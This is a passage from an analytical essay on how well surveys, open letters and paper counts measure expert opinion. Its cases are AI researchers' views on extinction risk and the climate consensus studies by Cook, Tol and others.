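The first term is about 0.96 for the London analysis and 0.85 for AI Impacts. If respondents and non-respondents differed by the same amount in both surveys, AI Impacts' higher response rate would reduce the error by only about a ninth. The error depends much more on the size of that difference.

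For the London survey, that difference would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the researchers who worry most about extinction were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, correcting for this would raise the share naming existential risk from 3.4% to about 6.6%, still a small minority.

AI Impacts tried to reduce the difference between its respondents and the field by offering people $50, sending many reminders and describing the subject vaguely as "the future of AI progress". These methods make the sample more representative by attracting people who wouldn't volunteer for a survey about extinction, but they also bring in more people who have never thought about the question.

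### Who stayed away in 2023

Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that well-cited researchers and those in industry were less likely to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her, and that such surveys probably attract junior people who get less email.

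The known differences don't all bias the result in the same direction. According to AI Impacts, women responded about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded 84% as often and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate lowered the result. Well-cited respondents were about as worried as the others, and the median in industry was at least 5%. Differences of this kind are very unlikely to have produced the headline figure.

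People who declined to take part because of their opinions are a more serious concern. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some required him to assume that someone would build machines better than people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, calling the extinction questions "baseless speculation" because they specified no mechanism. Dietterich's objection does not appear in the results, and any number van Erven gave counts the same as everyone else's despite his objection.

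Few people can have refused exactly as Dietterich did. AI Impacts says that only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. If 15 people in every 100 invited gave answers, fewer than three of the other 85 looked at the questions and left, which is about 3% of those who didn't respond. More people may have recognised the survey from its sender or from a previous year and deleted the email.

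In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part in its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences of such surveys, such as calls to slow AI down. AI Impacts suggests, based on these replies, that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, though it thinks even that is unlikely. It concludes that the effect on the results would be small.

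On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the result would be extremely bad. To calculate the worst case for this figure, we can assume that everyone who refused because of their opinions would have answered 0%, and that all the other non-respondents think like the people who answered.

| Non-respondents who refused and would say 0% | Everyone invited who would say 5% or more | Median for everyone invited |
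|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 5% |
| 10% | 53% | 5% |
| 25% | 46% | Below 5% |
| 50% | 33% | Below 5% |
| All | 9% | 0% |

With 10% refusing, the new median is the answer now at about the 45th percentile of respondents, which is still 5%. So Grace is right if her estimate is accurate. The median would drop below 5% once refusers made up about 16% of non-respondents, and two out of 12 is nearly 17%. Even if those 12 people had been a random sample, a poll that small would be compatible with any share from about 2% to 48%, so it can't rule out a median below 5%.

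The calculation is also harsher than the evidence warrants. Dietterich objected to the questions, but nothing he said implies he would have answered 0%. Some people may have declined because they thought the survey understated the danger. The median would be badly wrong only if many people refused and nearly all of them held the same view.

### How wording changes the answer

Even people who answer can give very different impressions depending on the question. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, in 2022. Of the respondents, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

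The headline of Improve the News' *Survey* described the 36% who agreed that a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible as researchers who "fear" one. But a person can find something plausible without expecting it, and someone who put the chance at 2% could reasonably have agreed. The 36% is therefore not the researchers' estimate of the chance. It also can't be compared directly with a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity.

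A lower threshold for "catastrophe" can make opinion look far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates from 272 experts through a Delphi study, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage. The experts could give these estimates and still think extinction very unlikely.

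Wording may also have affected the answers that Grace and colleagues collected. The median was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause an extinction-level outcome, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause one. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way that AI advances could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the difference may be partly chance, since the share who answered 10% or more was only four percentage points higher for the second. But naming a cause can make an outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

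The largest known effect of question format comes from Karger and colleagues' study of college graduates. Graduates who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Another group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* points out that the first median is 750,000 times the second.

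The examples and the format changed together, so either could have caused the drop. The lower number doesn't necessarily reflect what people believe, since someone who has just read about lightning may pick a number of about that size. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that 5% is hard to dismiss as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number when so many researchers gave 10% or more. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how AI researchers would answer in the other format. Surveyors could test this by giving each version to half of the researchers. If considered opinions are firmer, the two versions should produce closer answers among researchers who have thought a lot about the subject than among those who haven't.

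People can also misread a result after a survey is over. *A major flaw* mainly criticizes the handling of a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The Institute asked the experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after the criticism. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% while giving the rapid scenario no chance.

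### The survey of November 2026

The same problems affect the survey that Sandle covered in November 2026, in which a majority supported slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. He took the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond "a small group of safety campaigners". That conclusion holds only if campaigners weren't much more likely to answer than their colleagues, and if fewer researchers held this view before.

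The London survey offers only a rough earlier comparison. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of the survey's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Opposing the fastest possible development is a milder position than wanting to slow it, so support for a slowdown may have been below 40% in 2024. Opinion may well have shifted since then, as AI systems became much more capable. But the rise from four in ten to more than half can't be used to measure that shift, because the two surveys asked different questions.

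"Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies that many people would separate. A researcher who wants companies to spend an extra six months on testing falls in the same category as one who wants a permanent ban, much as Etzioni counted "more than 25 years" together with "never".

A majority this narrow could depend on whether the questionnaire offered a "no opinion" option. Suppose that 550 of 1,000 researchers favour slowing or stopping, and that 230 have hardly thought about it, the same proportion as in the 2023 survey. If those 230 split evenly, they supply 115 of the 550 supporters. If they had all been able to choose "no opinion" and had done so, 435 supporters would remain. That is 56% of those with a view but only 43.5% of everyone who answered, so it would no longer be accurate to report that more than half of AI researchers wanted a slowdown.

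## Signed statements and public warnings

Campaigners and journalists often cite open letters rather than surveys to show what AI researchers think. A survey team at least knows how many people it invited. The organisers of a letter usually begin with people they know, who pass it on to people they know. Nobody records how many people saw the letter and didn't sign, so nobody can calculate what share of those who saw it signed.

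A signature also records very little about the signer's opinion, because each person can only accept or refuse a single text, with no room to give a probability or a reservation. Someone who has worked on the question for ten years adds one to the total, as does someone who signed without much thought.

If everyone who signs a letter agrees with it, then

signatures = people in the field × share who agree × share of those who see the letter × share of those who then sign

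People who didn't sign a letter may disagree with it, may never have seen it, or may dislike petitions. Suppose 500 people sign in a field of 20,000. If half of the researchers who agree see the letter, and half of those sign, then 10% of the field agrees. If only a tenth see it, and half of those still sign, then 50% agrees. Some people also sign letters they disagree with, as two students found when they asked.

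### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total passed 50,000 within two months.

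The Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publishing. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of these early signers why they had agreed for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course. They emailed 143 people, choosing the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers, while others filled in a form.

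The letter warned of a race to build "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. Struckman and Kupiec report that a "large majority" of contributors did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, and that "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk. They give no exact number for either group. Every signer they heard from thought AI was developing too fast, but very few had signed hoping to get the pause.

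Some signatories disagreed with most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the letter to have an impact because of who else was signing. One signatory hadn't read all of it. Many wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public, and worried about misinformation, unemployment and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among those who feared extinction. He thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build such systems.

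Counting the letter's signers as people who expect a catastrophe would therefore be a mistake, but the interviews don't show that most signers reject the risk either. A person may not "envision" a disaster and still give it a 5% chance, and Vardi took no position, saying he was "not saying whether it's coming or not". Three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed nothing, and the tens of thousands who signed later may have had other motives.

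The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) began with a disclaimer that the answers did "not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories".

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a much narrower statement on 30 May 2023. Its signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who cared only about misinformation had little reason to sign, so these signatures are better evidence of concern about extinction than those on the pause letter. They don't show how likely the signers thought extinction was. A person who followed Koppel's reasoning would sign even if they put the probability at 1%, while another signer might put it at 50%.

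According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which guards against false names. Philosophers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia also signed, so the total number of signers isn't a count of AI researchers.

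### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's next large statement, launched on 22 October 2025, went much further and called for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the ban could be lifted only if most scientists agreed that the work would be safe and stay under control, and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

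The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch, and its website later showed 134,015. Anyone could sign, so the ninefold rise is not evidence that more AI researchers had come to agree.

Even the experts who signed may not all have meant the same thing by it. Russell described the text as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it", although the Institute had counted only the experts who signed. He also said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. In the Institute's poll, 5% supported the current unregulated development and 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone outside that 5%, which would include people with no opinion.

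### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing progress, but did not yet call for a slowdown. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

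The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the statement and thinks it is deliberately ambiguous, because a blunter text would have won fewer signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI and a colleague both signed, but Gao wrote of a "deadly race" and the colleague wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's misbehaving models or machines that replace humanity. A signature doesn't show which meaning the signer had in mind.

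akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Only 70 people had left a comment, so the reasoning of the other 94% is unknown. Another 267, nearly a quarter, had signed anonymously. Some researchers evidently agree with such statements but won't put their names to them in public, and an organiser who requires names will miss them.

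This statement is unusual because its signers had to work for an AI company, which makes it possible to estimate what share of eligible people signed. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
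| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. The employees include recruiters and sales staff, some of whom signed, and the Google signatures include people who work outside DeepMind. The statement had also been public for less than a day, so many employees may not have seen it.

The differences between companies may not reflect differences of opinion. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so an employee there had less to fear from signing and perhaps something to gain. The table suggests that at least several hundred people at these companies want the government to prepare for a slowdown, but it can't show what the other 96% think.

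### Counter-statements and dissenters

Days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Nvidia and other large technology firms had urged US policymakers not to ban open-source AI models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The two statements concern different policies, and a person could consistently sign both, so the lists of signers don't separate the worried from the unworried. Willison notes that Anthropic was missing from the open-model letter, but Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on such models. Another July statement, described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), had more than 200 signers, including economists and AI researchers. It was about jobs, so signing it doesn't reveal an opinion on extinction either.

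Individual critics have stated their views more clearly. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered the pause letter with an essay that called it misleading and objected to its focus on "sci-fi AI dangers". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, did not sign the extinction statement of May 2023, as The Decoder pointed out. The missing signature alone would not prove that he disagreed, but he has also argued publicly against the risk. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as calling an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

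These are considered opinions, with the same limits as those of worried researchers. Nobody knows how many colleagues agree with LeCun, who also runs an AI company and so has a stake in the answer. Sceptics also have less reason to organise than people who want governments to act on a danger they think is real, since sceptics may see nothing to petition for. A shortage of counter-petitions is therefore weak evidence that few researchers disagree.

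### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two colleagues who supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced AI, thought extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years.

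Two days later, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine researchers and executives, some more definite than others. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability for "literal extinction" but thought humanity would need luck to avoid the many ways AI could go badly.

Most of these people have worked on the technology or its safety for years, and some have seen models that outsiders haven't. Their statements are strong evidence against the claim that nobody who builds AI believes the warnings, since one sincere researcher would disprove it. Critics suspect that the warnings are meant to raise the companies' valuations or bring in regulation that favours them. That motive seems unlikely in Coxon's case, because he gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give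 up his own equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

Someone who makes sacrifices for a belief is sincere but can still be wrong. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess".

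The warnings also can't show how common such beliefs are. Nine people are a tiny fraction of the 26,000 in Trask's table, and the others may have stayed silent for many reasons. The nine didn't speak independently, since several were replying to Coxon or Hubinger in an exchange that millions of people were reading. Employees who agreed had an obvious opportunity to say so, while those who disagreed might have preferred not to contradict a colleague publicly. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so the selection problem with surveys of safety specialists applies to them too. It applies less to Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, though worried people may also be more likely to join Anthropic.

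The warnings also add few new people to earlier counts. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Thomas and Wolfe had all signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Russell signed all three of the earlier statements, so adding up the lists counts the same people repeatedly. People can also easily mistake a surge in coverage for a surge in concern. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that Coxon's message was familiar and asks why it spread when others hadn't.

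A change of mind by someone already engaged with the question would be more informative than a repeated warning. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. If Christiano used to expect this later, something he has learned since presumably changed his mind, and an outsider would want to know what it was.

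Some of the researchers also described their colleagues' views. Coxon said that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said such concern is common among her peers, and Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If these reports are accurate, they matter more than the nine opinions, because they cover people who never posted. But they may overstate how common concern is, because employees know most about the views of people they talk to, and worried people probably discuss AI risk mostly with each other.

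An anonymous survey inside the companies could test what Marks said about seniority. Grace and colleagues found no such pattern for citations or years of experience in 2023. But neither is the same as rank in a laboratory, and much has changed since then, so Marks could still be right.

### Counting signers within a fixed list

One way to supply a denominator is to choose an existing list of researchers before looking at the signatures, then count how many of them signed. The Center for AI Safety's press release names five signers who wrote standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, out of seven people who wrote those books. That is a high share, but the Center was presenting its most notable supporters and had no reason to mention groups in which hardly anyone had signed.

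*Voices of Innovation*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a better starting point. CSET identified leading US researchers by comparing the 100 with the most AI papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 50 has 50 papers with at least 50 citations each.) CSET was studying careers, so it had no reason to choose names that would make a petition look well supported.

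In an invented example, 30 of the 200 researchers on a fixed list signed a statement on extinction risk. A surveyor writes to a random 85 of the 170 who didn't sign, and all of them reply. Of these, 25 agree with the statement, 20 disagree, and 40 take no position. Among the 25 who agree, 16 never saw the statement but would have signed it, and nine saw it but never sign petitions. Doubling these numbers gives an estimate for all 170.

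| Method | Agree | Disagree | No position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count signatures only | At least 15% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Count every non-signer as opposed | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| Ask the non-signers | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Although non-signers outnumber signers by almost six to one, there are twice as many supporters as opponents. The surveyor should also write to the 30 signers, in case some of them are like Vardi, and ask everyone how much they have thought about the question.

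The choice of list still affects the answer. The most cited researchers tend to be older and better known, so organisers are more likely to have approached them. A list of everyone who published at one large conference represents the whole field better but includes more people who have never considered the subject.

### Project Steve

When no list of a field's members exists, limiting a count to people with one first name can serve as a substitute. The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, has for years collected signatures from scientists who doubt Darwinian evolution, and Faithwire (2019) reported that the total had reached 1,000. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, could easily have gathered more, but *Project Steve* explains that NCSE didn't want people to think "scientific issues are decided by who has the longer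 list". NCSE instead parodied the idea by collecting signatures for evolution only from scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban.

About 1% of Americans are named Steve or a variant of it, so each signer represents roughly 100 potential ones. NCSE's *Project Steve* (2025) announced the 1,500th Steve and estimated that at least 150,000 scientists would sign if any name were allowed. A list of 1,000 dissenters should contain about ten Steves. The comparison works because parents choose a name long before their child has a view on evolution, so Steves should think much as other scientists do. The count still gives only a minimum number of supporters. Converting it to a share would require knowing how many scientists are named Steve.

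*Pacing the Frontier* can be used to test the method because the number of signers is known. The first day's list had 867 named people, five of whom qualify: Stephanie Chan, Stephanie Weiss, Steve Mostovoy, Stephen McAleer and Steven Bills. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 500, but that is far too low. Chance could explain the shortfall, because a count of five is compatible with any total from about 160 to 1,170. The name may also be rarer among AI researchers than in the US population, since many researchers grew up in countries where few people are called Steve.

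With 1,500 Steves, chance matters much less, and the total they imply is so much larger than a list of 1,000 dissenters that even a large error in the 1% wouldn't change the conclusion. Opinion on AI risk is far more divided, so the method is probably too crude for it. Surveyors who have a conference's author list would do better to pick people from it at random and ask them what they think and how long they have thought about it.

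## Counts of papers: how climate studies treated those that took no position

Researchers can also measure opinion by counting published papers, which are available whether or not their authors answer emails or sign petitions. They have counted climate papers this way since at least 2004, and the results look far more decisive than those of any survey of AI researchers. But most climate papers don't say what causes global warming, and people on all sides have argued about how to count the ones that don't.

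### The 97% study

The best-known count came from volunteers at Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against mainstream climate science. In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) set out to count the papers that accepted that humans are causing global warming. In March 2012 they searched the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". After an update that May they had 12,465. They removed 521 that weren't peer-reviewed, weren't about climate or had no abstract, which left 11,944.

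Twenty-four volunteers rated the abstracts, and 12 of them did 97% of the rating. They saw the title and abstract but not the author or journal. Two people rated each abstract, and they initially disagreed on a third of the abstracts. They then compared their reasons anonymously, which reduced the disagreements to 16% of abstracts, and a third person settled those. *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature'* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) gives the number of abstracts at each level of the scale.

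| Level | What the abstract does | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | States that humans are causing warming, but not how much | 922 |
| 3 | Implies that humans are causing warming | 2,910 |
| 4a | Takes no position on the cause | 7,930 |
| 4b | States that the human role is uncertain | 40 |
| 5 | Implies that humans have had very little effect | 54 |
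| 6 | Rejects or minimises the human role, without a figure | 15 |
| 7 | States that humans are causing less than half of the warming | 9 |

In total, 66.4% of the abstracts took no position, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% called the cause uncertain. The team estimated the number of uncertain abstracts by rereading 1,000 of the 7,970 at level 4, finding five that expressed uncertainty, and scaling up. Because the sample contained only five, the true number could be from about 13 to 93, but this would change the final result by little more than a percentage point.

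These counts can produce three very different figures for agreement, depending on what happens to the 7,930 silent abstracts.

| Treatment of silent abstracts | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the denominator, but not as supporters | 3,896 ÷ 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Leave them out | 3,896 ÷ 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Count them as accepting human-caused warming | 11,826 ÷ 11,944 | 99.0% |

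Cook and colleagues reported both the 32.6% and the 97.1%, but the higher figure became famous and was often repeated without the explanation that it covered only abstracts taking a position. The economist Richard Tol, quoted in Econlib (2014), complained that others had cited the study as showing a consensus on the dangers of climate change or on the need for climate policy, when it "investigated neither".

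### What the authors said about their own papers

A paper can take a position that its abstract leaves out. To check for this, Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale, based on the full text. The 14% who replied rated 2,142 papers. By their ratings, 35.5% of the papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Of the papers whose abstracts the volunteers had rated as taking no position, the authors rated 54% as endorsements.

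Most papers in this group therefore seemed to take no position because the volunteers read only their abstracts. However, some of them rejected human-caused warming. Authors rated 39 of the 2,142 papers as rejecting it, a larger share than the volunteers had found from the abstracts. In their 2014 reply, Cook and colleagues extended the authors' ratings to the whole collection and estimated that about 7,600 papers took a position, of which 96.7% endorsed human-caused warming. That implies about 250 rejections, more than three times the 78 found in the abstracts.

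The authors who replied to the survey may not have been typical. They were also told to rate what each paper said, not what they believed, so the survey couldn't show the views of those whose papers were still rated as taking no position. One more question, about their own beliefs, would have addressed this.

### From 97% to 0.3%

Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015), in *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’*, used the same abstracts to argue that only 0.3% endorsed the consensus, which they defined as the view that humans have caused most of the warming since 1950. Only the 64 abstracts at level 1 contained a claim that strong, and Legates and colleagues judged that 23 of those didn't belong at that level. The remaining 41 are 0.3% of the 11,944 abstracts.

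This calculation combines the strictest definition of agreement with the largest possible denominator, which would make any view look rare. Only nine abstracts, or 0.08%, expressed the opposite view, that humans were causing less than half of the warming.

Legates and colleagues have a point about definitions. Cook and colleagues described the consensus as the view that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming, but an abstract at level 2 or 3 didn't have to say "most". Someone who thought humans were responsible for a third of the warming could have written one. The 97% is good evidence of agreement in climate papers that humans influence warming, but weaker evidence of agreement on how much.

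Tol (2014) made a more careful critique in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*. He wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct", but argued that the study had failed to demonstrate it. He estimated from the volunteers' disagreements that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong, and calculated that correcting them would lower the consensus to 91%.

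Cook and colleagues replied that this correction had created about 300 rejections that nobody had found. If 6.7% of the 7,970 abstracts at level 4 were rated wrongly, that would be about 534. Tol's method assumed that errors followed the same pattern at every level of the scale, so it moved 55% of the 534, or about 293, to the rejection side. But only 1.8% of the volunteers' disagreements about level 4 abstracts had ended in a rejection rating. At that rate, about 10 of the 534 would be rejections, and the consensus would stay at 97%.

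The reply is convincing. When two-thirds of the papers take no position and very few dissent, even a slightly wrong assumption about those two-thirds can produce more dissenting papers than the raters found.

Tol's objection to the choice of papers is stronger. Most of the papers were about the effects of climate change or about policy, rather than its causes. People who doubt that humans are warming the planet are less likely to study how to cut emissions, so papers on that subject come mostly from people who already accept human-caused warming. By Tol's figures, among papers that took a position, about 99% of those on effects and policy endorsed human-caused warming, compared with 93% to 94% of those on methods and past climates.

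Tol therefore describes the 97% as a "vote of confidence" by the wider field in the much smaller group that studies the causes of warming. An ecologist who mentions human-caused warming at the start of a paper on coral has probably not checked the physics. The endorsement shows that specialists have persuaded researchers in related fields, but it adds little independent evidence about the climate.

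The dispute over the quality of the ratings remains partly unresolved. Tol asked for data on who had rated each abstract and when, to help show whether tired or biased volunteers had affected the results. Cook and colleagues said that releasing more data would compromise the volunteers' anonymity. Tol was more conciliatory in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature’* (2016), where he suggested that clearer answers about the procedure would "establish it as our best estimate of the consensus".

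### Counting silence as acceptance

James Lawrence Powell, a geochemist, thinks 97% is too low. Of the abstracts that took no position, 4,528 were about the effects of global warming, and he finds it absurd to say that nobody knows whether the scientists who wrote them believe in it. His best example is the climate scientist James Hansen, one of the most prominent people to warn about global warming. Hansen had 22 papers in the collection, spread across four levels of the scale, and six were rated as taking no position. His views had not changed between papers, but in some, such as one about a volcanic eruption, he had no reason to discuss the cause of global warming.

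Cook and colleagues quote an explanation from the historian of science Naomi Oreskes for why papers take no position: scientists "generally focus their discussions on questions that are still disputed or unanswered". Powell checked 500 recent articles on plate tectonics, 261 abstracts from a journal of evolutionary biology and 100 articles on lunar craters. He found none that explicitly endorsed the accepted theory and none that rejected it. Excluding papers that took no position would therefore leave none from which to calculate a rate of agreement.

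Oreskes's count shows how much the result depends on the treatment of papers that took no position. In 2004 she reported on 928 abstracts about global climate change, none of which disagreed with the consensus. She found that 75% supported it, according to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*. She reached that figure by assuming that papers on the effects of warming and on ways to limit it implicitly accepted that humans were causing it. Cook's volunteers rated almost the same set of papers under stricter rules and found that 28% supported the consensus and 72% took no position. Authors rated 71 of these papers themselves and put the supporting share at 69%. That suggests her assumption was roughly right, at least for the papers whose authors replied.

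Powell counted only explicit rejections and treated every other article as acceptance. Among 24,210 articles from 2013 and 2014, he found five rejections. Across five reviews that could be counted this way, he found 31 rejections in 54,195 articles, which he reported as 99.94% agreement.

Andy Skuce, one of Cook's co-authors, argues in Skeptical Science's *James Powell is wrong about the 99.99% AGW consensus* that Powell makes the same mistake as critics who count silence as doubt. Skuce looked at 65 articles on plate tectonics and found five that implied acceptance of the theory, for instance by mentioning colliding continents. Cook's method would therefore give a sensible answer of 100%, though from only five papers. Skuce also notes that 28 of the 1,189 authors who rated their own work (2.4%) had written a paper rejecting human-caused warming to some degree. If only one scientist in 10,000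 disagreed, as Powell claimed, a group that size would probably contain none.

Powell's method misses dissent for two reasons. He counts only explicit rejections. Cook's collection had 24 of these, or 78 rejections including the implied ones. Powell also reads only abstracts, and authors' ratings of their own papers suggest that the full papers contain about 250 rejections.

Those ratings also allow a rough estimate of how strongly the lack of a rejection in an abstract supports acceptance. Nearly every paper that accepts human-caused warming has an abstract that doesn't reject it. Judging from Tol's figures, the same is true of about half or more of the 39 papers whose authors said they rejected it. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, so the lack of a rejection is only weak evidence of acceptance.

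The ratio must be lower still if it measures what authors believe, because sceptics also write papers on other subjects. Cook's volunteers rated one paper by Roy Spencer, a climate scientist and well-known sceptic, as a rejection and five others as taking no position. The astrophysicist Nir Shaviv complained that they had rated one of his papers as an endorsement when his work attributed part of the warming to the sun. He said he couldn't put this more explicitly "because of the refereeing".

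Powell makes a stronger argument when he says that scientists with evidence against an accepted theory have good reason to publish it. Skuce agrees, adding that a surprising result is more likely than a familiar one to appear in an abstract. By this reasoning, Cook's method might overstate dissent, because dissenters mention their position while supporters see no need to. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from abstracts alone which is larger.

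### A larger count in 2021

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the count for papers published since 2012. They searched for "climate change" without requiring the word "global", which returned 88,125 papers, and took a random sample of 3,000. After removing 282 that weren't about climate science itself, they found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. Agreement was 99.85% if papers that took no position were counted as accepting human-caused climate change, and 99.53% if they were left out, as in Cook's count.

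They also searched all 88,125 papers for dissent. They identified words that were unusually common in the papers Cook's volunteers had rated as sceptical, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and had software rank the whole collection by those words. They then read the top 1,000 abstracts and found 28 sceptical ones, 12 of them among the first 50. Together with those found in the random sample, this made 31 sceptical papers, so agreement in the whole collection can't be higher than about 99.97%.

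Most of these sceptical papers would not have appeared under Cook's narrower search terms. A count can therefore miss dissent at the search stage if dissenters use different words for the subject.

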